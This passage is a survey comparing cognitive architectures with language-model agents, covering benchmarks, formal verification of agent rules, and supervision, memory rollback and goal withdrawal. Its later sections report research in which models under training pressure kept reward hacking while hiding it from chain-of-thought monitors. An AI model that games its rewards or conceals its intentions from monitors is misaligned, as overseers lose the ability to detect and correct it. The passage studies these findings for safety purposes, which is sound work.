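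In exchange for this safety, the agent can supply only what the compiler has found, so it cannot write a summary or a piece of code, or use general knowledge to work out a value. The test could show little of this weakness because its answer key excluded values that require outside knowledge. System 1 agents still did worse on a database of clinical trials, where they filled in 82.9% of values on average, compared with 95.4% for language models with reasoning.

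Some of the other results need careful interpretation. On requests with a missing value, Tzanis and Klontzas report that System 1 agents behaved correctly in 86 to 94% of cases and language models in at most 5.7%. But to count as correct, an agent had to choose the tool and leave the value empty, so a language model that asked the user for the missing value without calling a tool would have failed. The language models also had no system prompt telling them not to guess, whereas the researchers had improved the compiler over many rounds on a separate set of requests.

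The effect of the design is also hard to separate from that of the decision model. Five of the six decision models are built on language models that were also tested. One scored at least 2.6 points higher on whole requests than the language model it was built on, while another did slightly worse than the one it was built on. The most accurate System 1 agent took 10.1 seconds per request, against 4.5 for the most accurate language-model agent, though a slightly less accurate one needed only 2.6. The test included no leading commercial models because the aim was to keep patient data on site.

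### Trials that the language model wins

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners for household robots. All three used the same language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) and the same skills, and were tested on the same seven chores across 1,350 runs. The simplest was a version of ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model set intermediate goals and a symbolic planner with hand-written knowledge worked out the steps. The third kept a weighted list of guesses about where things were and searched for the best action. ReAct completed 45.3% of its runs, and the other two completed about 32% and 33%.

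The symbolic planner often stopped once it had carried out its steps, without checking whether it had finished the whole chore. Objects failed to reach their destination in 34.9% of its runs, compared with 12.9% for ReAct. When an object was not in the house, ReAct sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched. A BDI agent's condition for dropping an impossible goal addresses this problem, but none of the three planners was a complete cognitive architecture.

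Symbolic planners also lose some of their advantage when nobody has described the domain for them. In *Grounded in Imagination* (2026), a planner that reasons in ordinary language completed 75.0% of its runs, against 67.1% for a symbolic planner that relied on a language model to write its world model on the spot. The symbolic planner did very well at finding a single object, a task where rooms and containers are easy to describe formally.

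Results can differ between tasks even for the same pair of systems. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), Qi, Lyu and colleagues had a language model write a program to control an agent, then compared that agent with an ordinary one that used the same model and harness. For telecom customer service, success meant completing a task in all four attempts.

| Test | Agent run by a program | Ordinary agent | Cost of the program-run agent |
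|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service | 71.9% | 47.4% | About one thirteenth |
| General research questions (GAIA) | 72.7% | 76.4% | About 1.1 times as much |
| Office tasks on a website (WorkArena) | 62.4% | 84.9% | About 2.4 times as much |

The 22.5-point gap on WorkArena (p = 0.041) deserves more attention than Qi and colleagues give it when they call the results statistically indistinguishable. The program did best where many tasks shared one procedure and the agent could reuse it. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) explains that a fixed script costs almost nothing to run but is likely to break when somebody phrases a request differently, while an agent can handle the new wording but incurs the cost of the whole procedure again.

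### What a fair comparison needs

A fair trial would give both designs the same knowledge and engineering effort, use current models, test both designs on tasks that neither team has seen, and report the full cost. The two main comparisons only partly meet these requirements.

| Requirement | HARMONIC | System 1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal knowledge | Same procedures, but the models had to request them | Same requests and tool descriptions |
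| Equal engineering effort | A mature architecture against a plain harness | A tuned compiler against models with no system prompt |
| Current models | Early 2026 | Open models that fit on one processor |
| Unseen tasks | One scenario, which OntoAgent's scripts cover | New requests, with the code frozen beforehand |
| Cost | No figures | Time and energy per request, but not development time |

Equal effort is the hardest condition to arrange in a comparison of the two designs. Oruganti and colleagues found that writing the procedures in prose took about as much work and expertise as adding the same knowledge to OntoAgent. A fair trial could give each team the same hours and manuals, and let the language-model team spend some of its time on checks in the harness. For the ship's robot, the test might include a pump with no spare in the storeroom, or a mechanic who gives the wrong part number.

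Researchers must also decide what to hold fixed. *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, model version, context window and time limit the same, but lets each harness use its own prompts and retry rules. *EvoX* (2026) proposes writing such decisions down in advance as a "fairness contract" and checking the actual requests to the model against it.

Comparing a cognitive architecture with a language-model agent requires testing more than one language model, because the same harness can help one model and hinder another. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares agents on board games, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 33.3% in one harness and 63.9% in another, while a DeepSeek model scored 58.3% in both. The size of Qwen's gap is very uncertain because there were only 18 matched pairs of games per model, but a cognitive architecture tested only against Qwen in its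 lower-scoring harness could look much better than it is.

Which design costs less depends on how many tasks the agent will do. If a cognitive architecture costs F dollars more to build and saves s dollars per task, it pays for itself after F/s tasks. For example, if it costs $10,000 more to build and lowers the cost of a task from $0.50 to $0.05, it breaks even after about 22,000 tasks. A telecom company might handle that many in a week, but a ship's engine room never would. This calculation assumes that both designs make equally serious mistakes equally often. If a wrong part can disable an engine, a small difference in reliability may be worth far more than the savings per task.

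## Proving properties of an agent's rules before it runs

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, so a robot that has completed a thousand errands may still fail on the next one. If an agent's rules are explicit, a program can sometimes cover every case through model checking. A developer describes the agent as a set of states with possible steps between them, then specifies a property, for example that the robot never drives while its arm is extended. The model checker searches every state the agent can reach and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, mentions a control system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. A model checker found an error in it that would have made the vibrations worse.

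Production rules suit this method because each one already describes a step, with conditions that specify the states where it applies and actions that specify what changes. A neural network has no such list of steps. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* considers agents made of feed-forward networks, which are far simpler than a language model, in environments where the same action can have different results. It proves that no algorithm can always determine whether such an agent could reach a given state. An algorithm can check a limited number of steps, but this takes a great deal of computation.

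### An agent with four states

A standard teaching example for Soar is an agent that may be hungry, thirsty or both. If it is hungry, it eats. If it is only thirsty, it drinks. When it is neither, it stops. Two yes-or-no variables give four states:

| State | Hungry | Thirsty | What the agent does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | Eats | C |
| B | yes | no | Eats | D |
| C | no | yes | Drinks | D |
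| D | no | no | Stops | None |

Model checkers usually take properties in temporal logic, where F means "at some point in the future" and G means "always". The two properties to check are:

- F (stopped): the agent always halts in the end;
- F (not hungry and not thirsty): it eventually meets both needs.

The agent goes from A to C and then to D. It goes directly to D from B or C, and it stops in D. Both properties therefore hold from every starting state, and the agent needs at most two actions.

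Small changes to the rules can break one property or both. If the stop rule tests only for hunger and takes priority over drinking, the agent goes from A to C and stops there, still thirsty, so only the first property holds. If eating always makes the agent thirsty and drinking always makes it hungry, the agent alternates between B and C forever, and that loop is a counterexample to both properties.

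*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) uses this agent as one of three toy models, along with a memory task, in which facts with more associations take longer to recall, and a water jug puzzle. The researchers wrote all three in both ACT-R and Soar, then translated them by hand into the language of nuXmv, a model checker, using the Common Model as a shared vocabulary. The analysis section states that they ran no automated verification, although the abstract gives the impression that they did. The study shows that such models can be written in a checkable form, but it does not prove anything about how they behave.

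The translations also left out chunking, random retrieval and ACT-R's activation. The last omission is serious for the memory task, because the differences in recall time come from activation. Ganeriwala and colleagues found translating by hand tedious and prone to error, and they plan to write a compiler to do it.

### A copilot written in Soar

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues had already built an automatic translator for Soar, described in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021). They built it for a project with NASA on urban air mobility, or short passenger flights within a city. Their Soar agent acts as copilot to a human pilot, who makes the final decisions. In one scenario, tall buildings make GPS unreliable, and the agent has to detect this by comparing GPS with two other position sensors. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad,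 and the agent proposes another place to land.

The proof has two layers, the first of which concerns the team of pilot and copilot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote down what the copilot must do and what they expect of the pilot, such as answering every warning about a sensor. They then proved that if both meet these requirements, the team has nine properties. One is that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

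The second layer is meant to show that the Soar agent itself meets its requirements. The translator turns each rule into a possible step. For example, one Soar rule proposes the takeoff operator if the current task is takeoff, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. In nuXmv, this becomes a statement that the next operator is takeoff under those conditions and otherwise stays the same. A small control module imitates Soar's decision cycle by alternating between selecting a rule and applying it. The imitation is rough because the translator supports only two levels of priority, while Soar has the series of preferences described earlier.

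Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the landing. The longest runs took 67 and 140 steps. Some queries tested whether a limit always holds, such as a maximum throttle setting of 1.0. Others tested whether one event leads to another, for example, whether a large GPS error leads the agent to mark the sensor as unreliable.

The whole process, including simulation, revealed nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. One throttle rule covered values below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past its maximum. In another case, the agent recommended a new sensor without checking that it was reliable.

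Translation errors can make such proofs unreliable. When the translator gave a variable the wrong type, the checker passed properties that should have failed. A developer can guard against this by including a few properties known to be false and making sure that the checker rejects them.

The properties Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved about the agent also don't exactly match those the team proof assumes. They could not express all of the assumed requirements exactly in nuXmv, so they checked the closest equivalents.

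### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 proof assumed that the pilot responds to warnings. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues removed that assumption in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025), and two requirements failed. The first requires the pilot to respond. The second limits when the aircraft may keep using an unreliable sensor. In the two-step counterexample, the active sensor is unreliable and another is available, but the pilot does not respond and the aircraft keeps using the unreliable one.

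In the simulation, the agent switches sensors itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. The formal model that produced the counterexample evidently lacks this step, so the proof applies to a slightly different agent from the one simulated.

The 2025 agent also uses reinforcement learning to learn when a pilot wants to hear about a sensor error. Its designers limited this learning to two levels between the normal range, where the agent never warns the pilot, and the safety range, where it always does. The formal model includes the messages between pilot and agent but not the learning algorithm. This is a sensible way to combine proof with learning, because the requirements for the normal and safety ranges do not depend on what the agent has learned. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine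 Teams* that the project proved each requirement again after adding a learning function of this kind.

### ACT-R models with clocks

ACT-R predicts how long each mental step takes, so a formal model of it has to include time. A timed automaton does this with clocks, so that a step from one state to another can depend on how much time has passed. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) uses one automaton for each rule, one for each fact in memory, and others for the architecture's modules. The model checker Uppaal can then look for a deadlock, where no rule can fire although the task is unfinished. It can also check whether the ACT-R model always reaches the right answer, and whether it could do so in the time people take.

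They measured the cost with models that add two numbers by counting. A separate test used a published model of spatial reasoning.

| Model | Size | States searched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, nine counting steps | 4 rules, 1,000 facts | 165 | 2.7 seconds |
| Addition, 999 counting steps | 4 rules, 1,000 facts | 29,931 | About 4 minutes |
| Addition with a rule for each counting fact | 1,000 rules | 17,230 | 11.9 seconds |
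| Spatial reasoning | About 40 rules, under 10 learned facts | 701 | 0.15 seconds |

For the addition models, the checker confirmed that every run ends with the correct sum. For the spatial model, it confirmed that no combination of two premises and a conclusion leads to deadlock. All the checks ran on a laptop.

The state counts are small because the model has almost no choices when it counts. In the second row, each additional fact adds only 30 states. An agent that could use its 1,000 facts in any order would have far more states.

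Langenfeld and colleagues simplified ACT-R in two ways. When several facts match a request, the checker tries them all, which covers any choice ACT-R would make. They also assumed perfect memory, so the proof does not cover cases where a real ACT-R model might get stuck because a fact's activation is too low for the model to recall it. They translated the rules by hand, as Ganeriwala and colleagues did later, but they did run the checker. *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R* adds a formal definition of the architecture and uses it to prove that the timed automata represent ACT-R correctly.

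### Checking what an agent believes and intends

Developers can verify properties of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's reasons as well as its actions. For example, they could check that whenever a rover believes its route is blocked, it eventually drops its intention to use that route. This catches an agent that does the right thing for the wrong reason and would therefore act differently in slightly different circumstances.

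Developers can write an agent in a BDI language called Gwendolen and check it with AJPF, an extension of a model checker for Java programs. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes using these tools on agents that change while they work. Suppose a Mars rover keeps failing to get from one point to another. It would mark that action as unreliable, look for a replacement or learn a new description of what the action does, and repair its plan. AJPF would then check the repaired plan before the rover used it.

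This is a position paper, so it contains no proofs, sizes or running times. Stringer and colleagues accept that their design may be unsuitable where learning from failure is dangerous, as with drones, and that a controlled stop would be safer there.

### How quickly the number of states grows

An agent with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states. The hungry-thirsty agent has four, while an agent with 20 variables has 1,048,576. A checker that visited a million states per second would need about a second for 20 variables, 13 days for 40 and 36 years for 50. When several agents work together, their numbers of states multiply, so three robots with 1,000 states each have a billion joint states.

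Checkers rarely have to visit every state individually, because many states are unreachable and a single formula can represent a huge set of states. Gordon mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked in this way, but she adds that many of these techniques work only for certain kinds of system and that few are fully automatic.

The developer can also leave out details that do not affect the property. In the copilot project, a separate program calculates position errors and alternative routes, and the Soar rules use only the results. This makes the rules easier to check, but the proof does not cover the calculations.

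### A proof about a model of the world

A proof has the same weakness as the plan checkers described earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* states that verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". Even with a proof that it never puts cast iron in the dishwasher, a robot could still put a cast-iron pan there if its camera software labels the pan as steel.

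Bhattacharyya and colleagues at first let the sensor readings take any value, and the checker returned counterexamples that they did not consider realistic. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. In another, the sensors failed but recovered before the agent could diagnose the fault. They then limited how readings could change, using a template based on a flight simulator. These limits are reasonable for the throttle case, since the aircraft does take off at full power. They are more doubtful for the sensor case, because a real GPS signal might well fail and come back within seconds. Every such restriction makes a proof easier to obtain but narrows what it covers, so any report of the result should state the restrictions.

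### When the agent learns new rules

Soar's chunking adds rules that earlier proofs don't cover, and Gordon warns that even this simple mechanism can make a system much less predictable. Her source is a private communication from members of the Soar project, so the warning rests on expert opinion, not measurements.

Gordon's solution is to have agents start with a verified plan and recheck it after every change before continuing. If a property fails, the agent uses the counterexample to choose a different change or to repair the plan. A full check may take too long in the middle of a task, so Gordon developed two kinds of shortcut. She proved that certain changes can never break certain classes of property, so they need no new check. For other changes, she wrote algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan. In her tests, one of these algorithms was up to half a billion times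 faster than rechecking the whole plan.

Whether a property still holds after a rule change depends partly on the kind of change. Deleting the hungry-thirsty agent's rule for drinking cannot break a property such as "the agent never drinks when it is not thirsty", because the agent can now do less, but it does break the property that the agent eventually meets both needs.

A similar distinction applies to what Soar learns. *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues) describes a Soar agent that flies a drone after the radio link to the ground fails. The agent waits one or eight minutes before turning back, depending on how many people live below. Two of its procedures covered lightly populated areas, which led to ties between different waiting times. Through chunking, the agent learned to prefer a two-minute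 timer to a four-minute one.

The researchers then translated the agent, with its learned rules, into Uppaal and checked six requirements. One was that the agent starts a timer whenever it loses the link. The last was that learned rules resolve ties, and its two parts took an average of 1.21 and 20.85 seconds to check. Neogi and colleagues take these times as evidence that the approach scales, but testing one small agent is not enough to establish that.

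The rule about timers only ranks options the agent already had. If a developer has proved that a harmful event cannot happen whichever permitted option the agent picks, a new ranking cannot invalidate the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* uses the same idea, and learning does not invalidate its guarantees as long as the learner chooses among verified actions. A learned rule that proposes a new option, like the film rule in CogRec, may add possibilities the proof did not cover, so the developer has to run the checker again.

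Rechecking is much harder if learning changes a neural network. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* describes repeatedly verifying a network during learning as computationally infeasible. Its method instead verifies a simpler, symbolic version of the agent's policy at each stage.

### What remains provable with a language model inside

In a design that combines a cognitive architecture with a language model, the developer can replace the model with a variable that can take any value at each step, so any proof must hold for every possible sequence of replies. This extends a technique used in the earlier projects. Gordon's plans list the actions an agent may take in each state but leave open how it chooses among them. Langenfeld and colleagues likewise leave open how the agent chooses among matching facts.

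Suppose a language model controls the kitchen robot, and the developer wants to be sure that the robot never leaves the oven on with its door open. The model can output any command, but ordinary code carries out a command only if a rule allows it. At the start, the door is closed and the oven is off.

| Door | Oven | Requests that the code carries out | Requests that it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
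| Closed | Off | Open the door, turn the oven on | None of these |
| Open | Off | Close the door | Turn the oven on |
| Closed | On | Turn the oven off | Open the door |

No permitted request leads to the fourth state, with the door open and the oven on. This is true even if the model is badly trained, misinterprets the user, or follows an instruction that somebody hid in a recipe on the web. The developer can also replace the model with a newer one without repeating the proof. If the developer had forgotten the rule about opening the door, the checker would have returned a two-step counterexample, turning the oven on and then opening the door.

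The proof depends on where the rules get their facts. Here, sensors report the state of the door and the oven. If the language model reported this from a camera image instead, its reports could also take any value, and the property would fail. People can also open the oven door. Once the developer adds that step to the formal model, the robot can no longer prevent the fourth state, and its rules can guarantee at most that it then turns the oven off.

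Some properties about finishing can also be proved. If the harness ends every run after 100 calls to the model, and each call and action has a time limit, the robot always halts. The same method can't prove that the robot cooks dinner, because the model could make 100 useless requests. With an arbitrary model in the hungry-thirsty agent, the first property can still be guaranteed, but the second cannot.

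For the same reason, these proofs can guarantee limits on actions but not good judgement by the model. The robot could heat an empty dish, or roast a chicken for five hours, without breaking a rule. A developer who thinks of the second problem can add a two-hour limit and prove that it holds. But each such rule needs a condition that somebody can state in advance and a program can test, and nobody has one for whether a meal is good.

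The bound's usefulness depends on the agent's tools. The oven has a handful of commands with known effects. A coding agent may be able to run any command on a computer, and a rule that allows this permits almost everything. The developer could confine the agent to one folder and prove that it never changes a file anywhere else, but the agent could still write a program in that folder that miscalculates every customer's bill.

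## Supervising and correcting an agent while it runs

A proof can rule out an agent leaving the oven on with its door open, but it can't rule out a dry chicken or a wrong bill. Somebody has to notice such mistakes while the agent is working, find out what led to them, and change something. The difficulty depends on which parts of the agent a person can inspect and change.

### Where a person can look and intervene

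| Point | In a cognitive architecture | Nearest equivalent in a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current goals | Read or delete a goal in working memory | Edit the task list or send a message; the old request stays in the history |
| Working memory | Read or change a single element | Read or edit the prompt before the harness sends it |
| Rules | Disable, correct or add a rule | Change the instructions, a written procedure or a check in the harness |
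| Stored memories | Replace a fact | Edit the notes or the searchable store; some summaries are unreadable |
| Selection step | See all the candidates and preferences, and prohibit one | See the action the model has requested, and approve or refuse it |
| Stopping | Halt between two decisions | Halt between two calls to the model, or cancel a running tool |

Soar and language-model agents differ most at the selection step. When Soar chooses between the sink and the dishwasher, a supervisor can see both candidates and the preferences that determined the choice, whereas with a language-model agent the supervisor usually sees only the choice.

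A harness can still put a firm control there. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the model only proposes actions, and the application in which the agent runs (the host) authorises them. The harness has permission modes, asks a person to confirm some actions, limits where each memory applies, and keeps a trace that people can replay after a failure. Jin and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees safety.

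Asking for confirmation too often makes supervisors less careful. An agent that asked before each of 200 tool calls an hour would ask every 18 seconds on average, and few people would read the hundredth request as carefully as the first. Thomson and Bastian, in *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models*, cite research showing that people tend to trust an AI too little at first and too much once they have used it for a while. A developer can reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, though the supervisor then sees less of the agent's ordinary work.

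People should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation, whether it is built on a cognitive architecture or a language model. A switch that cuts off a robot's motors or a coding agent's access to its tools works even if the agent has misunderstood the situation. But stopping a robot immediately may leave a pan on a hot stove, so the robot also needs a safe way to finish or abandon what it is doing.

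### Withdrawing a goal halfway

Suppose a user has asked the kitchen robot to bake a cake for a party on Saturday. The robot has ordered cream, turned on the oven and set off to fetch flour when the user says that the party is off. In a Soar agent, the correction would go roughly like this:

1. The message enters working memory. A rule that somebody has written recognises it as a withdrawal and proposes an operator that deletes the cake goal. A developer with access to the running agent could also delete the goal directly.
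2. The rule that proposed fetching flour had the cake goal among its conditions. It no longer matches, so Soar withdraws the proposal and discards any substate that depended on the goal.
3. The motors may still be carrying out the last command, so another rule has to tell them to stop.
4. The oven is still on and the cream is on its way. Further rules have to propose turning off the oven and cancelling the order.

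Rules the robot learned while baking are harmless if they check for the goal before they act. A copy of the goal in semantic memory is a bigger problem, because the robot might retrieve it on Saturday morning and start baking again.

In a language-model agent, the harness adds the withdrawal to the next prompt as another message, below the original request. A current model will probably treat the later message as taking precedence, and it may account for the oven and the cream without any rule about them. That is an advantage over a Soar agent whose developer forgot to write the clean-up rules. However, nothing in the basic loop deletes the goal. It may remain in a plan file, in the agent's notes, in a reminder set for Saturday, or in the instructions of a second agent that is designing the icing. If the harness then compacts the conversation, and the summary includes the plan but omits the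 cancellation, the robot may resume baking.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls such a leftover goal a stale commitment. Its survey of 435 works found that researchers rarely test whether a cancelled obligation stops influencing the agent's actions. A developer can test this by cancelling a task at a random point in each of, say, 100 runs and counting the later actions that still serve the old goal. Some of the cancellations can be timed to fall just before a compaction or a restart.

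A harness can also enforce the user's decision to cancel a goal. It can store each goal with its status, link every reminder and tool request to a goal, and refuse any request linked to a cancelled goal. The model might link a request to the wrong goal, so expensive or irreversible actions need a further check.

The order for cream needs separate treatment, since deleting a record does not recall a delivery. Ding and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a system that borrows a method from databases. It pairs each step of a task with a compensating action, such as cancelling the order or returning the goods, which it can run if the task is abandoned later.

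### Who may write, retire and restore memories

The leftover cake goal is one case of a wider problem with lasting memory. When an agent resets after every task, most of its mistakes disappear with its memories. Ding and colleagues survey always-on agents, whose behaviour depends on what they have stored from earlier tasks, whether or not they run continuously. Besides facts, these agents store open tasks, permissions, passwords and conditions for acting unprompted. A harmless memory can gradually come to control what the agent does. In one of the survey's examples, a preference for fast checkout becomes, over many conversations, permission to skip confirming a purchase.

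The survey proposes that each memory record who authorised it, where it applies, where it came from and which actions it has influenced. It also lists five conditions that an agent should maintain whenever its memory changes. The examples here apply these conditions to the kitchen robot.

| Condition | What it requires | How the robot could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | A memory can influence actions only while a current permission covers it | It keeps buying groceries after its owner has withdrawn the use of a card |
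| Scope non-expansion | No change silently widens where a memory applies | It cooks a guest's meal to its owner's taste for chillies |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting a memory also removes it from summaries and other copies | It deletes a visitor's medical details but keeps a summary that mentions them |
| Provenance preservation | A summary retains enough about its sources for people to check it | It notes that a sauce is free of nuts, but not that this came from an advertisement |
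| Rollback traceability | Each action has a link to the memories behind it | After someone corrects a false note, nobody can tell which orders it caused |

Ding and colleagues recommend writing new memories to a waiting area first. The agent can form a memory from anything it encounters, but that memory cannot affect its actions until a check confirms that the memory's source is trustworthy and its authority is current. They also point out that the right query can still find a memory retired by letting it fade, so fading does not delete it. A user who asks a robot to forget something needs to know that the copies have been deleted too.

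Restoring an earlier memory is the least developed of these operations. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving memories and only 27 offer any way to roll back. Those 27 cover three kinds of rollback, which undo a change to a stored fact, part of a task, or an effect on the outside world. These counts reflect what researchers have worked on and are weak evidence of how well any of it functions.

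Restoring can also cause new errors. If the robot returns to yesterday's memory after a bad edit, it gets back yesterday's permissions and the goal of baking a cake, so the harness has to reapply every withdrawal made since then before the robot continues. The harness also needs a record of the requests already sent, because a restored agent may word the order for cream slightly differently, and the shop would then treat it as a second order.

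A log that nobody can alter helps people find out what went wrong, but it also preserves information that a user has asked the agent to delete. The survey does not resolve this conflict. A developer could record when a memory was deleted without keeping its contents. That would protect the user's privacy but make some later mistakes impossible to explain.

Ding and colleagues say that Soar and ACT-R enforce the boundaries between kinds of memory, which many language-model agents mark only with a tag. But separating facts from rules does not determine who may change them. For a Soar robot in a house with four people, a developer would still have to add a record of who supplied each fact and whom it concerns.

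### Does the record show what caused the action?

To correct the cause of an action, a supervisor has to know what the cause was. Soar's trace can list the rules that fired, the facts they matched and the preferences that settled the choice. The trace shows what caused the action because Soar used these rules, facts and preferences to choose it. If a robot running Soar put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, a developer can disable a rule listed in the trace, restart from the same state and see whether the robot does it again.

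However, the trace does not show why the camera software labelled the pan as steel. In a design that combines a cognitive architecture with a language model, the trace includes the model's reply but not how the model produced it.

Part of a language-model agent's trajectory is just as dependable, because the harness records the tool requests it carried out and their results. The written reasoning is less dependable because it may omit the factor that decided the answer. It does affect the answer, since the model generates each token from all the text before it, but so do the rest of the prompt and the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes written reasoning as valuable for safety research but warns that it can be incomplete.

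A developer can test a stated reason by removing it. Suppose the robot writes that it is going to the pantry because of a note about eggs. The developer deletes the note, along with any copies, and runs the same step 20 times. If the robot still goes to the pantry as often as before, the note was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. The test takes many runs because the model's replies vary, and it covers only one reason at a time.

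According to Thomson and Bastian, people can manage with a functional explanation when they already have a good sense of what the system can do, but they need a mechanistic one when it makes an error. For example, "The eggs are in the pantry" is enough explanation when a robot comes back with eggs. If it comes back with onions, the supervisor needs to know which part failed, and a plausible explanation from the language model may identify the wrong one. Thomson and Bastian also suggest that a cognitive architecture might detect fabricated output from a language model, though they call this mostly speculation.

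### A penalty that changed the reasoning more than the behaviour

Training can make written reasoning less informative without anyone intending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in question are known as reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

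| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A supervisor who searched the reasoning for signs of hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46.

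In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in March 2025. Its paper *CoT Monitoring* calls written reasoning a promising new way to monitor models, since people checking agents by hand are unlikely to keep up as the agents' work becomes more complex. According to TheZvi's summary of the results in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning and went on hacking. The technique in that title is training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it.

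The rule is hard to follow in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several such accidents. It warns that people may miss misbehaviour in the affected models or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers start their training from the earlier models' reasoning. It adds that the claims in Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so the accidents weaken them only to a limited extent.

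Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when the model came out because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. A developer who buys access to a model therefore can't easily judge how far to trust its reasoning. Checking the agent's actions and their results is a better basis for control, and the reasoning can provide additional clues.

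Soar's trace is less prone to this problem because it is a by-product of the rules that ran. Changing the trace would require changing the rules. But if the robot uses a language model to turn the trace into a friendly explanation, the user is again reading text that may leave out the cause.

### The safety case for explicit parts

Since 2022, several writers have argued that agents made of explicit parts would be easier to control than one large network trained end to end. Most of them were writing about language-model agents that had been given the memories and control steps of a cognitive architecture.

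In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd (2023) bases the case for supervising these agents on their use of ordinary language. Such an agent receives its main goals as sentences and does much of its thinking in sentences that people can read. Its goals can include accepting correction. The harness can repeat those goals often enough that the agent does not forget them, and can call in a person when a plan might break an ethical goal, change the agent's goals or remove it from human control. Herd also argues that the safety measures would need few extra resources, because people were going to build these agents anyway. He warns against leaving the decision about when to call a person entirely to the agent.

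Others wanted to divide the work in a way that makes the system safer. In 2022, Eric Drexler proposed an "open agency", in which separate people or AI systems set goals, generate plans, choose among them, carry them out and assess the results. No single system controls the whole sequence, and people can inspect a plan before anything acts on it. Fan and Lan's design similarly has a separate governor that decides whether to act on the model's proposals.

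Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, put a number on the benefit. They start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the chance that people lose control of an AGI with catastrophic results. He multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable systems that seek power (40%);
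- some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power (65%);
- this grows until humanity permanently loses control (40%);
- the loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents lower the first and third probabilities very substantially and the second moderately, which would cut the total roughly tenfold. For instance, values of 13%, 50% and 16% for the first three steps would give about 1%. If the third stayed at 40%, the total would be about 2.5%. Much of the claimed benefit therefore depends on agents being easier to contain after something goes wrong.

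Their main reason is that rewards are a poor way to specify a goal. In one experiment they describe, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the agent just flipped the red brick over. In another, an agent learned to open chests where keys were scarce, and later collected keys for their own sake where they were plentiful. A language agent can instead read its goal as a sentence in a file that also lists its beliefs and plans, and people can read and edit that file.

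This argument is good for the file but weaker for the model that interprets it, because developers train language models with rewards too. The hacks in Google's run are the same kind of failure as the upturned brick. A comment on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum version, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, raises this point by asking what protects the underlying model from attack. It also questions whether such agents would be fast enough to compete with other designs.

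The AI company Conjecture aimed to restrict what happens inside the model as well. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) sets the goal of building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A bounded system is one whose abilities and possible effects people can limit in advance. *Cognitive Emulation* proposes imitating humanlike ways of solving problems instead of training one opaque system to produce results by any method. The company's later *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* promised systems that show how they work in readable language and let users edit their methods.

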